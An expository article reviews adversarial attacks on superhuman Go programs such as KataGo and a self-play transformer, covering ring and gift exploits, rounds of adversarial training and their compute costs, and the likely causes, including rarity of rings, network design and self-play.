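KataGo's developers wanted to keep their program strong at ordinary Go, so they devoted only a small fraction of its training to positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for a better defence. They also wanted to see how the defender would fare against a series of attacks instead of one.

The researchers started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they first trained the network against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. The network played 18% of its games against this adversary and the rest against itself. Because the network learns only from its own moves, a game against the adversary yields half as much policy training data as a self-play game, so about 90% of that data still came from self-play. In trial runs, a self-play share of 80% or less often weakened the network badly,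 while a share of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. When the network's win rate stopped rising, the researchers froze the network and trained the adversary against it. They stopped training the adversary once it won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.

The price of each round, in GPU-days, was very uneven:

| Round | Training the network | Training the adversary | The adversary's new ring |
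|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Has an eye and surrounds a small living group |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Surrounds a very large group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Smaller and nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Cuts a small group off from the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Like round 4, but larger |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Much like round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Surrounds a group with kos, usually two or three |
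| 8 | 32 | 308 | Surrounds a group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Surrounds a small diamond with no kos |

At 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because the games from all previous rounds remained in its training data. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terrible Go, and it stayed vulnerable at very low search. Even the final network, which had the longest defence run, lost about a quarter of its 8-visit games against an adversary it had trained on.

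Over the nine rounds, the researchers spent 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, 18 times as much. The imbalance became a problem in several later rounds, when the network practised against weak attacks. The first two adversaries progressed to playing a network that used 1,024 visits, but the fifth reached only 32 visits, and the sixth and eighth only 16. The ninth adversary, which had more training, beat all the earlier networks even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier low counts do not show that the defence had begun to hold.

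It also beat the final network, which had not trained against it. In the published version of the paper, Tseng and colleagues report a 90% win rate. The attack won 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, though the attack had never trained against more than 512. By their count, it used 26% as much computation as the final network. The network's total includes about 6,300 GPU-days spent on the adversaries it trained against. Without those, the figure rises to about a third.

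The defensive training made the final network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 rating points below the 2022 network, though still far above any human.

### Adversaries from outside the series

The ninth adversary had followed the defence through every round, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two others against only the finished network. One began from an early version of the original adversary, before it had settled on rings. It also learned to capture rings, although an adversary from the same starting point had found a different weakness in the December 2023 network.

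The researchers called it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move. It also gets KataGo to link parts of its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. It is normally very safe, because if the opponent plays one of the two points between the pairs, the owner plays the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo connects, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing any of several stones the adversary had left exposed.

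This adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the researchers' figure for the network's own training. It won 81% of its games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The other adversary was trained from a version of the original adversary that had already learned to capture rings, and it opens its games by passing several times. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

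The adversaries use 600 visits, so they might have been winning at the lower setting by looking further ahead. The researchers checked this by reducing the adversary's search. With no search, the atari adversary still won 13% of its games against the network at 512 visits, so most of its success can't have come from searching more than its opponent.

At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of its games against the defended network after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the 2022 network. But at thousands of visits, the defended network was much harder to beat. Once the original adversary had found its ring strategy, it quickly succeeded against high search as well, but both new adversaries stalled.

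A stalled attack may still improve. The original adversary had also seemed stuck before its win rate jumped, and the researchers couldn't tell from the training curve whether the atari adversary would do the same. The ninth adversary won games against the network at 65,536 visits, so the network was still exploitable with that much search.

### Rings that look alike to people

To a Go player, the rings in these attacks are variations on one idea. The group inside may be a diamond or a sprawling shape with kos in it, and the ring may lie in a corner or near the centre, but the defender should respond in much the same way. The inner group has few liberties and little chance of gaining more, so KataGo can remove the threat by capturing it before the adversary captures the ring. Against the atari adversary, KataGo only needs to avoid filling the ring's own last liberties. Tseng and colleagues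 think that an amateur could find such moves virtually every time, and that anyone who knew how to beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

This is an expert judgement about the positions, not the result of testing amateurs against each new ring. Under the team's human standard, a person takes over at well-chosen moments. This also makes the task easier than in a real game, because a player who is handed the board at move 198 has some reason to suspect that move matters. Still, novices beat the original adversary in complete games without such help, and the new rings require the same kind of reply.

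Tseng and colleagues mention that some beginners might resist the attack without understanding it, because they rush to capture stones that are already dead. This habit wastes moves, but it would also remove the inner group before it could do any harm. As these players improve, they learn to leave dead stones alone and lose their accidental protection. A network could pick up the same habit from adversarial training. It would then beat every ring adversary without having a general way of judging rings, so even a completely successful defence would need further tests before anyone could conclude that the network had learned the concept.

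### Beating the defended networks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended bot in 14 of 15 games, found the December 2023 network much harder to beat. Pelrine first tried to copy the continuous adversary, which depends on a particular arrangement of cutting stones inside the ring. More than 20 attempts failed against the network at 512 visits. Pelrine repeatedly built the ring and surrounded it, but KataGo responded to the threat in time.

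In the successful game, Pelrine disguised the decisive threat. A string of white stones, the "tail", hung off KataGo's ring. At move 277 Pelrine, playing Black, made a move that threatened to cut off the tail and also took a liberty from the ring. Connecting the tail would have lost KataGo the ring. KataGo instead let Black capture the tail, and was still well ahead provided that the ring survived. It could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere at move 280. Black filled another liberty, and the ring was lost. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits for the critical move, it made the same mistake.

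The big adversary's method was far easier to copy. Pelrine beat the same network with it on the third attempt, this time at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the inner group large without leaving KataGo room to invade it or connect the ring to other stones. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for its ring although there were still points to take elsewhere, which may mean it had begun to detect a danger. But it then failed to stop Pelrine from walling the ring in. Its last chance came at move 232, when attacking Black's top-left group would have led to a seki between that group and the ring. With the ring temporarily safe, KataGo could have captured another of the groups around it. KataGo did not play the attack, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

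Human wins fell from 14 in 15 games to one in more than 20 and one in three, so the training on rings had made the attack much harder for a human. But the network did worse against the larger ring even though it searched eight times as much, which suggests that its defence depended heavily on the kind of ring it faced. A player who counted liberties would have more to count in the larger ring but could use the same method for both.

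### How far the training carried over

Some of what the networks learned from the first few kinds of ring applied to a kind they hadn't practised on. The best evidence comes from their games against the continuous adversary, which learned its attack against KataGo's December 2023 network. The networks from the nine-round experiment never trained against this adversary, but from the 2022 network to the network of round 4, each did better against it than the one before. After that they stopped improving, and the final network lost only about 5% of its games against the adversary.

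The defence failed in the opposite direction. The ninth adversary had never played the December 2023 network, but it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. By then that network had trained for a year on rings that the developers and other players had collected. Since the adversary had trained against a different network with a different defence, the two networks must have shared a weakness that neither kind of training had removed.

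The networks seem to have learned rules that work for a range of rings and fail outside it. Memorising the positions they had seen would not have helped against the continuous adversary, and if they had learned to judge rings in general, the ninth adversary's small diamond would probably not have beaten two of them. These rules are still heuristics under the definition used here, though better ones than the 2022 network had. KataGo also learned to resist the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one. Its earlier practice may have helped, but the comparison is only rough because KataGo had changed to a new network design in between and started a larger share of its games from rings.

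David Wu thinks that people make too much of the differences between the adversaries. Once an adversary has found one weakness that wins, it gains nothing by finding a second, so the kind of ring it ends up with is largely an accident. The ring can have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing a group outside it, trying to make eyes, or both. Its connections may be solid or loose, and there may or may not be a ko. These five features alone give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, and the number of liberties and the size of the ring add more. Wu points out that ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and that professionals who have studied them all their lives still get some of them wrong.

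The adversaries won positions in which an amateur could have saved the ring by capturing a group with few liberties. Losing a difficult fight over a ring would not be evidence that the network lacked a general concept of liberties, because a player who understands capturing races still gets the hard ones wrong. But that player should still find the easy ones easy when the stones form a ring. Wu's explanation is that too little of what KataGo learns about ordinary races carries over to rings, and that rings are too rare in self-play for it to learn them separately. This accounts for the failed defences, but it means Wu concedes much of the case against the network, since a general concept of liberties would let those lessons carry over. Wu expects many flaws to remain, including some in positions that people find simple.

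Wu's point also affects how much more adversarial training could achieve. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. An average round of their experiment took about 570 GPU-days to find a new ring and about 30 to learn a defence. At that rate, finding an attack for each of the 108 combinations would take about 61,000 GPU-days, nearly three times the compute used to train the 2022 network. This is only an illustration, since one round may cover several combinations and the real variety is far greater than 108. The researchers propose looking for ways to find attacks with less compute, or for training methods that let a network learn more from each attack.

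## Network design, self-play and the rarity of rings

The networks that trained on ring positions were still convolutional and still learned mainly by playing themselves. Researchers have suspected both traits of causing the weakness. A third possible cause is that large rings are too rare in the training games.

Convolution may lead networks to misjudge rings because, apart from global pooling, information passes only between neighbouring points. Wu's double counting is one way this could go wrong. Self-play may also contribute, since both players have the same blind spots. If both rate a doomed ring as safe, neither attacks it, and the result of the game doesn't correct the mistake. Rarity could explain the misjudgement without either of these factors. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so misjudging them adds almost nothing to a network's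 training loss.

These causes could work together, and self-play may be part of the reason that rings are rare. But if only one of them were at work, networks that differ from KataGo in the right way would tell them apart:

| If the only cause is | A transformer trained by self-play | A convolutional network trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | judges rings well | misjudges rings |
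| Self-play | misjudges rings | judges rings well |
| Rarity of rings | misjudges rings | misjudges rings |

Comparing KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo can't separate the effects of convolution from those of self-play, because all three programs use both. They do show that some smaller design changes don't help. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that the original AlphaZero network had no part that could take in the whole board at once, which is why KataGo has global pooling. Yet KataGo misjudges rings, as does ELF, which reproduces AlphaZero's design. Extra depth didn't help KataGo either. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, whose main target had 40 blocks of layers, won all 50 games against a 60-block KataGo network from just before the training on rings began, playing at 200 visits.

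### A transformer that learned from its own games

In the discussion *Go has been un-solved*, later retitled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu also considered transformers, the design behind modern language models. Wu had no idea whether they would have less trouble with rings, and knew of nobody who had tried them in Go. Tseng and colleagues later trained one to play Go.

A transformer divides its input into pieces and lets every piece draw on every other piece directly, through an operation called attention. For piece i, a simple version computes

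$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}} .$$

Here q, k and v are lists of numbers that the network computes for each piece, and d is the length of q and k. The weight a_ij is large when q_i and k_j match well. The network therefore learns which other parts of the board matter to piece i, and information can cross the whole board in one layer.

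The team's transformer had 16 layers and divided the board into squares of 2 by 2 points. It kept KataGo's inputs and output layers but replaced the convolutional layers between them. It learned only from self-play games, its own and those of its smaller predecessors. The team had no access to KataGo's collection of unusual starting positions, so nobody had added rings to the transformer's training.

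Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days. The team estimates its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just under the highest rating any human has reached, 3,877, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. A version that split 65,536 visits among 64 threads, which weakens play somewhat, ranked as high as ninth on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. According to FAR AI's page on the experiment, it beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li.

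The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against one at 512 visits. When its attack fails, it loses almost the entire board. In a sample of games on FAR AI's page, it lost four by 261.5 to 337.5 points and won four by 86.5 to 130.5. After a further 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer is probably superhuman.

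Including the original adversary's training, the attack used 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times what the transformer used. The result therefore doesn't show that someone starting from scratch could beat this transformer with little compute. But the transformer does misjudge rings, and the choice between the three causes depends on that.

One win shows how persistent the error is. The adversary completed its inner group by move 49, and the transformer closed its ring around that group at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, the remedy an amateur would look for, but the adversary built another group in the space. By move 283 nothing could save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger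 early.

As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar self-play settings. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

They also tested versions saved during training. Both networks became vulnerable early and showed no sign of recovering, and the stronger versions tended to be more vulnerable. Each larger transformer started from random weights and first trained on the smaller one's recorded games. Vulnerability fell at the switch and then rose quickly during this stage, before the new network had played any games of its own. A new network can evidently pick up the weakness from the games it trains on.

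### What is left of the case against convolution

Convolution is not a necessary cause, since the transformer can also be attacked. In the comments on *Beyond the board*, a forum post about these experiments, the writer Gwern Branwen withdrew an earlier conjecture that convolutions might be inherently vulnerable. Branwen added that the attack on the transformer looked different, so the original might still have been convolutional in some sense. Wu replied that both attacks use rings.

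An earlier commenter suggested that if convolutional networks could not detect rings at all, training against rings in one corner would teach the network to play cautiously there. The adversary would then move to another corner, the network would adapt to that corner and forget the first, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. In the nine-round experiment, however, the networks kept beating the old adversaries, so forgetting doesn't explain why new ones succeeded.

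Convolution may still make the problem worse. The convolutional control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues see this as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

A more serious objection is that 16 layers may be too few. Attention can reach any point in one layer, but identifying which stones belong to the ring can take several. In principle, five layers are enough for the 24-stone ring discussed earlier, where the farthest stone is 12 steps away. Suppose the first layer gives each stone's representation information about its neighbours in the chain, and each later layer adds information from the representations of the farthest stones already covered. The reach then doubles with each layer, from 1 stone to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Training may never produce such a method, though,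 and a deeper network would have room for slower ones.

Tseng and colleagues tested the objection that the transformer was vulnerable only because it lacked depth. If so, it should have coped better on smaller boards, where there is less to connect. But it remained highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, and they constructed an 11-by-11 position with a ring that it misjudged at 512 visits. A few more layers are therefore unlikely to help. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

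### A mixed network trained on human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues in Taiwan, describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. (This Wu is not KataGo's creator.) The design relies on convolution to handle local shapes and attention to connect distant ones. ResTNet treats each point of the board as a separate token, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer grouped four points into each token.

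The researchers first used self-play to train networks with different arrangements of six blocks on 9-by-9 boards. The best arrangement had two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, then the same three again. It won 60.8% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for an all-convolutional network and 39.85% for an all-transformer network. For 19-by-19 boards, they compared a ten-block network that mixed both block types with one of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server instead of using self-play.

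They tested both networks on 24 recorded games in which Wang and colleagues' original adversary had faced KataGo and a ring had formed:

| Measure | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error about who will own the points | 2.58 ± 0.59 | 1.07 ± 0.37 |
| "Attack probability" against the original adversary | 70.44% ± 3.34 | 23.91% ± 3.13 |

The first measure uses an output like KataGo's ownership forecast, which ranges from 1 for a point Black will own to −1 for a point White will own. If White will capture a black stone, the correct value at that point is −1, and a forecast of 1 gives a squared error of 4. The average of 2.58 presumably refers to the stones of the ring, because an average that high over the whole board would mean that the network misjudged most of it.

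On that reading, the convolutional network was typically wrong about who would own the ring. The mixed network did much better, but its average error of 1.07 is still too high for a network that judges rings reliably. A network that answered 0 everywhere, meaning "no idea", would have an error of exactly 1. The mixed network's average could come from many right answers and a few confident wrong ones. If every answer were either 1 or −1, it would be wrong about 27% of the time, against 65% for the convolutional network.

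For the second measure, the researchers set up a position from each recorded game, with the ring already on the board, and had the network play on against the original adversary. The network had to find the moves that would save the ring and win the game. They played each position 30 times, for a total of 720 games. The attack probability is the share of these games in which the adversary's attack succeeded.

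The margins of error are probably too narrow, since 30 games from one position tend to go the same way. If the starting position decided every game, the margins would be about 17 or 18 percentage points. Even then, a drop from 70% to 24% would be hard to attribute to chance.

This test of ResTNet is weaker than training a new adversary against it, which nobody appears to have done. The positions came from games against KataGo, and the adversary had never trained against ResTNet. With search, the May 2023 KataGo network won every test game against the original adversary but often lost to the retrained one. ResTNet still lost almost a quarter of these games, although starting with the ring in place gave the adversary an advantage it wouldn't have in a full game.

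The convolutional network's failure may be the more informative result about the three causes. The network learned from human games and never played itself, but it still misjudged rings, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. General weakness at Go does not easily explain the failure either, because the mixed network was only slightly stronger in ordinary play and saved most of the same positions. Against another set of KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6% of its games and the mixed network won 60.9%, a difference of about 50 rating points.

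This weakens an inference that Tseng and colleagues drew from their transformer. After ruling out convolution, they considered self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Self-play could still have contributed to KataGo's vulnerability. But the human players on Tygem were not copies of each other, and presumably many of them understood rings, yet a network trained on a million of their games did not learn to handle them.

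The rarity of large rings can explain both failures. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, Wu notes that large rings are also hard to find in professional games. If Wu's figure of 0.1% holds for Tygem, the million games contained fewer than a thousand useful examples.

Network design also matters, since both of Ju and colleagues' 19-by-19 networks learned from the same games but the mixed one judged rings much better. The results are consistent with each other if networks misjudge rings because they are rare, and design affects how much a network can learn from the few it sees. It is unclear why the mixed network did so much better while a pure transformer remained easy to exploit. The mixed network and the pure transformer differed in size, training data and how they divided the board, and they were tested differently.

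### How many examples count as few

KataGo's public training run has produced about 106 million games since November 2020. If only 0.01% of ordinary games (a tenth of Wu's upper limit) contain a large ring at risk, that run would include more than 10,000 such games, far more than a human beginner would need.

Wu makes the same contrast in the Go Magic interview, saying that people can often understand the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of every variation. Wu also gives a second rule that fails on rings. Players must tell real eyes from false ones, which the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill. As a rough rule, a one-point eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four diagonally adjacent points. The two-headed dragon is a ring with two eyes that look false by this rule. But the ring's two parts meet at both eyes, so each part has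 two liberties that the opponent cannot fill, and the group lives. This also confuses people at first, but they usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

The results of adding rings to KataGo's training partly support the argument from rarity. About two months after the additions began, Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's forecasts for many ring positions, with further improvement from one network to the next. In the later interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But it still fails on some ring positions, and Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rarity explains why training left the error in place, but not why so little of what the network learns about one kind of ring carries over to another.

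### Training against varied opponents

If self-play contributes to the problem, training a program against a wider range of opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues suggest several existing methods that might do this.

One method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of players and records how each does against the others. It uses these results to compute an equilibrium mixture, a set of probabilities for choosing among the players such that no player in the collection beats the mixture on average. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

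Rock-paper-scissors shows how this avoids the endless chase described earlier. The method starts with only rock and adds paper, which beats it. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the method adds scissors next. With all three in the collection, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new player can beat it.

The nine-round experiment resembled this method in keeping games against earlier adversaries in the training data. But each adversary trained mainly against the newest network, and nobody computed an equilibrium mixture. The method would also require a lot of computation in Go, because new attacks take so much to find.

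A league also keeps many players, but gives them different roles. DeepMind used one for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Some players trained to be strong against everyone, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in particular members. An exploiter serves much the same purpose as the ring adversary, except that its victims keep learning from their losses.

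DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, trains against itself rather than a collection of opponents, but it changes the reward to penalize moving too far from a reference strategy. Once play settles down, the current strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. This reduces the cycling seen in ordinary self-play and moves the program towards a Nash equilibrium. In practice a program only approximates one, and the approximation could still contain a misjudgement about a rare shape.

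The direct evidence that varied opponents improve robustness comes from much simpler games. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained players against populations of opponents in two low-dimensional environments. New attackers then needed more training to exploit these players, and larger populations gave more protection.

No published study appears to have trained a Go program in any of these ways and then tested it against ring attacks. Such a program would have to discover rings during training, which took Wang and colleagues' adversary about half of its run. It would then have to learn something from them that applies to other rings, which adversarial training has not yet achieved.

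### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo began to move away from purely convolutional networks in 2026. According to the log of KataGo's public training run, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official release to support transformers. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the public run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By 15 September they reported that training was fast and healthy, but that problems with it were probably keeping the transformers below full strength.

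This makes one of Tseng and colleagues' findings out of date. Their transformer trained more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computation during play, and they thought the design was less suited to Go. KataGo's developers have evidently overcome these problems.

The log has no results for the new networks on ring positions, and nobody appears to have published any. Unlike the 2024 transformer, these networks were trained in KataGo's public run, which has included games that start from ring positions since December 2022. Playing the old adversaries against them would be a useful start, but finding out whether they can judge rings in general would take a new adversary.

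## Other simple patterns that strong Go programs misjudge

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because they are rare, it should also misjudge other rare situations. It does, and so do other strong programs, but rarity explains some of the known failures better than others.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network that did not involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on capturing rings, and trained it for another 1,697 GPU-days. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits. Its training, including the earlier stage, took about 6% as much compute as the network's.

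The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones in a shape that Go players call "send two, return one". Suppose p, q and r are three points in a row, and White has a stone on q whose only liberties are p and r. If White plays p, the two white stones have one liberty left, r, and Black captures both by playing there. The new black stone is in atari, so White would expect to capture it by playing q again. But that would leave one white stone on q, with p and r empty, as before White played p. The superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, so White can't recapture.

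In the adversary's games, this exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, which is a disaster for KataGo. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal, and a person would not offer it. In the example, White could play r instead and connect to the white stones beyond it.

Some rule sets use a variant called situational superko, which forbids repeating a board position only if the same player is to move. White was to move before the gift and Black would be to move after the recapture, so this variant allows White to recapture. KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, so one can test the rule's effect by changing that input without moving any stones. David Wu looked at the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions did not vary with the rule. Another input marks moves that superko currently forbids,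 but it probably comes too late to help, since White's recapture is not a possible move until Black has taken the two stones.

Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where they are harmless because the moves were played in a different order. For example, if White's first stone was on p and the second on q, the recapture leaves a stone on q where there had been one on p, so the board position is new and the move is legal. A network that always predicts that White will get one stone back will therefore nearly always be right.

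Only two or three moves separate the gift from the forbidden recapture, so extra search corrects this error more easily than errors about rings. Tseng and colleagues compared how much extra search helped KataGo against each adversary with how much it helped against a copy of itself held at a fixed amount of search. By that standard, KataGo did fairly well against the gift adversary, but not against the strongest ring adversaries.

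The adversary did not do as well against other KataGo networks. But Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the adversary had probably specialised in leading one network into them. Wu gives a similar explanation for why the ring adversary rarely beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The gift attack is weaker evidence of missing concepts than the ring attack. Most people who avoided the gift would do so because it gains nothing, without working out what superko forbids.

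### Ladders

Ladders are much more common than superko problems, and they are often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker chases a chain of stones diagonally across the board, repeating the same pattern of moves. The chain is captured if it runs into the edge, but if it first reaches a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker, it escapes and usually leaves the attacker badly overextended. A ladder can last for dozens of moves, but it hardly branches, so a beginner can read it by checking what lies along the diagonal.

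Even so, ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, as Shih and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as common to many programs. It is worst early in training and with little search, but it still occurs when programs simulate thousands of lines per move. KataGo avoids it with hand-coded ladder inputs. This remedy is available only for flaws that someone has noticed and can write code for.

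Ju and colleagues tested whether their two 19-by-19 networks, one convolutional and one mixing convolution with attention, had learned to read ladders. They collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from human games, half escapes and half captures. They then froze each network and trained a small added output to predict whether the chain would escape. On 166,500 separate positions, this output was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one.

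The scoring was stricter than a simple choice between escape and capture, so the lower figure can't be judged against the 50% expected from a coin toss. The target was 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture, and any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong, so a network that was always unsure would have scored zero. The mixed network may therefore have made fewer mistakes or been unsure less often. The test also shows only that the network contains information about ladders, not that it uses that information to choose moves.

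*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) gives direct evidence that a convolutional network can learn and use a procedure that spans the board. Du studied Leela Zero, whose inputs contain no information about ladders. She made 50 pairs of boards, one with a ladder breaker and one without, and measured the probability that the policy gave to continuing the ladder as the attacker. The probability averaged 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

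Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, replacing some of its activations with those from the matching boards that had one. Nobody has reported this kind of intervention for rings. Replacing a single channel, out of 256, across the first five layers (1,805 numbers in total) moved the logarithm of the move's probability 79.9% of the way to its value with a breaker. On these averages, that would lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. No other channel had an effect above 15.7%. Information can travel at most two points per layer in this network, and the channel responded to the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

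Leela Zero's procedure is still narrower than a beginner's. The channel hardly changed when Du removed the ladder by moving a stone, so it responds to possible breakers whether or not they matter. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. A ladder that has already run some distance should be easier to read, since fewer moves remain. Du's explanation is that long ladders are very rare in the training games because players almost never play them out.

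### Large groups, mirrored moves and a hand-made puzzle

Wang and colleagues list several other known failures, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. Programs sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is in atari (capturable on the next move), although an intermediate player would easily see it. These groups need not form rings. In the comments on Du's post, Wu cites positions where Leela Zero cannot detect that a large group is in atari, and concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a correct way to count. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem, but they may mark a ring only when it is too late to save it.

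Some failures on the list are less surprising. Other programs still play parts of the most complicated corner openings badly, as most people would. In mirror Go, a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but the program has most of the game to find a good move that happens to break the symmetry.

Wang and colleagues consider the ring weakness unusual because it combines three features. It affects the best programs even when they search heavily, exploiting it consistently wins the game, and it doesn't depend on an exact position. The gift attack lacks the first feature, since it succeeds less often as the program searches more.

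The team also built a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for KataGo. Black has several disconnected groups beside a large white one. If White plays between two black groups, Black can connect them; otherwise, Black can connect any pair. This eventually joins all the black groups, and Black captures the white one and wins. But when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

Even a slight misunderstanding can produce such a high failure rate, because one missed reply can lose the game. If White makes ten threats and Black answers each correctly 95% of the time, Black answers all ten correctly in only about 60% of games (0.95^10). A person who sees the rule applies it every time, whereas KataGo evaluates the position afresh on each turn.

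### Stones that shouldn't matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two pointless stones to positions from recorded games and looked for cases where the program's judgement changed. They placed the stones inside territory that one player already held, where an extra stone usually changes nothing.

To check that the stones were pointless, they used KataGo with 800 simulated lines per move as an examiner. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the winning probability, v the estimate of the program under attack, s the original position and s′ the altered one. In their basic test of the value estimate, an attack succeeded if

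$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge 0.5.$$

The conditions are that the examiner's evaluation changes little, the program's evaluation of the original position is about right, and its evaluation of the altered position is badly wrong. The first and third conditions together imply that v(s′) must differ from V(s) by at least 0.4. The researchers could check this without running the examiner on the altered position, and this check ruled out more than 99% of candidates. A similar test for moves required the program to switch from a good move to one the examiner rated much worse.

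Without search, KataGo failed the test for moves in 92% of games when the researchers added two stones. They also tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from DeepMind, had played against itself. With 50 simulated lines, just below the lower of the two estimates of where superhuman play starts, KataGo's value estimate went badly wrong in 11 games, and it switched to a much worse move in 13. With 25 lines, it switched to a much worse move in all 19.

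The mistakes were often obvious to people. In a sample of 100 examples, three amateurs quickly recognised the added stones as pointless 90% of the time. They could identify every bad move by programs without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search.

Wang and colleagues object that the setting is unrealistic. The network's input includes recent moves, so adding a pointless stone of KataGo's colour makes it look as if KataGo had just played there. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

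This is a sound objection to the method as an attack, but we can still learn something about the network from the errors. Lan and colleagues found that the programs made many of them because they relied too heavily on the last move. In one example, KataGo without search found the right move once its input showed a relevant white stone as the last one played. When they averaged the policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of the two-stone attack against KataGo without search fell from 100% to 89%, and that of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%. In ordinary games the last move usually indicates where the next one belongs, so a network can do well by giving it a lot of weight.

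The method can't find every kind of error, because the program checking the judgments is also KataGo. If the checker and the program being tested misjudge a position in the same way, as could easily happen with a ring, the test records no mistake.

### Games with known answers

Nobody can compute perfect play in full-size Go, so researchers can only measure how often a program departs from it in smaller games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers.

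Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares, of which the top-left one is poisoned. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses. Each position s has a Grundy number,

$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable in one move}\},$$

where mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when g = 0, so the winning method is always to leave the opponent a position with g = 0.

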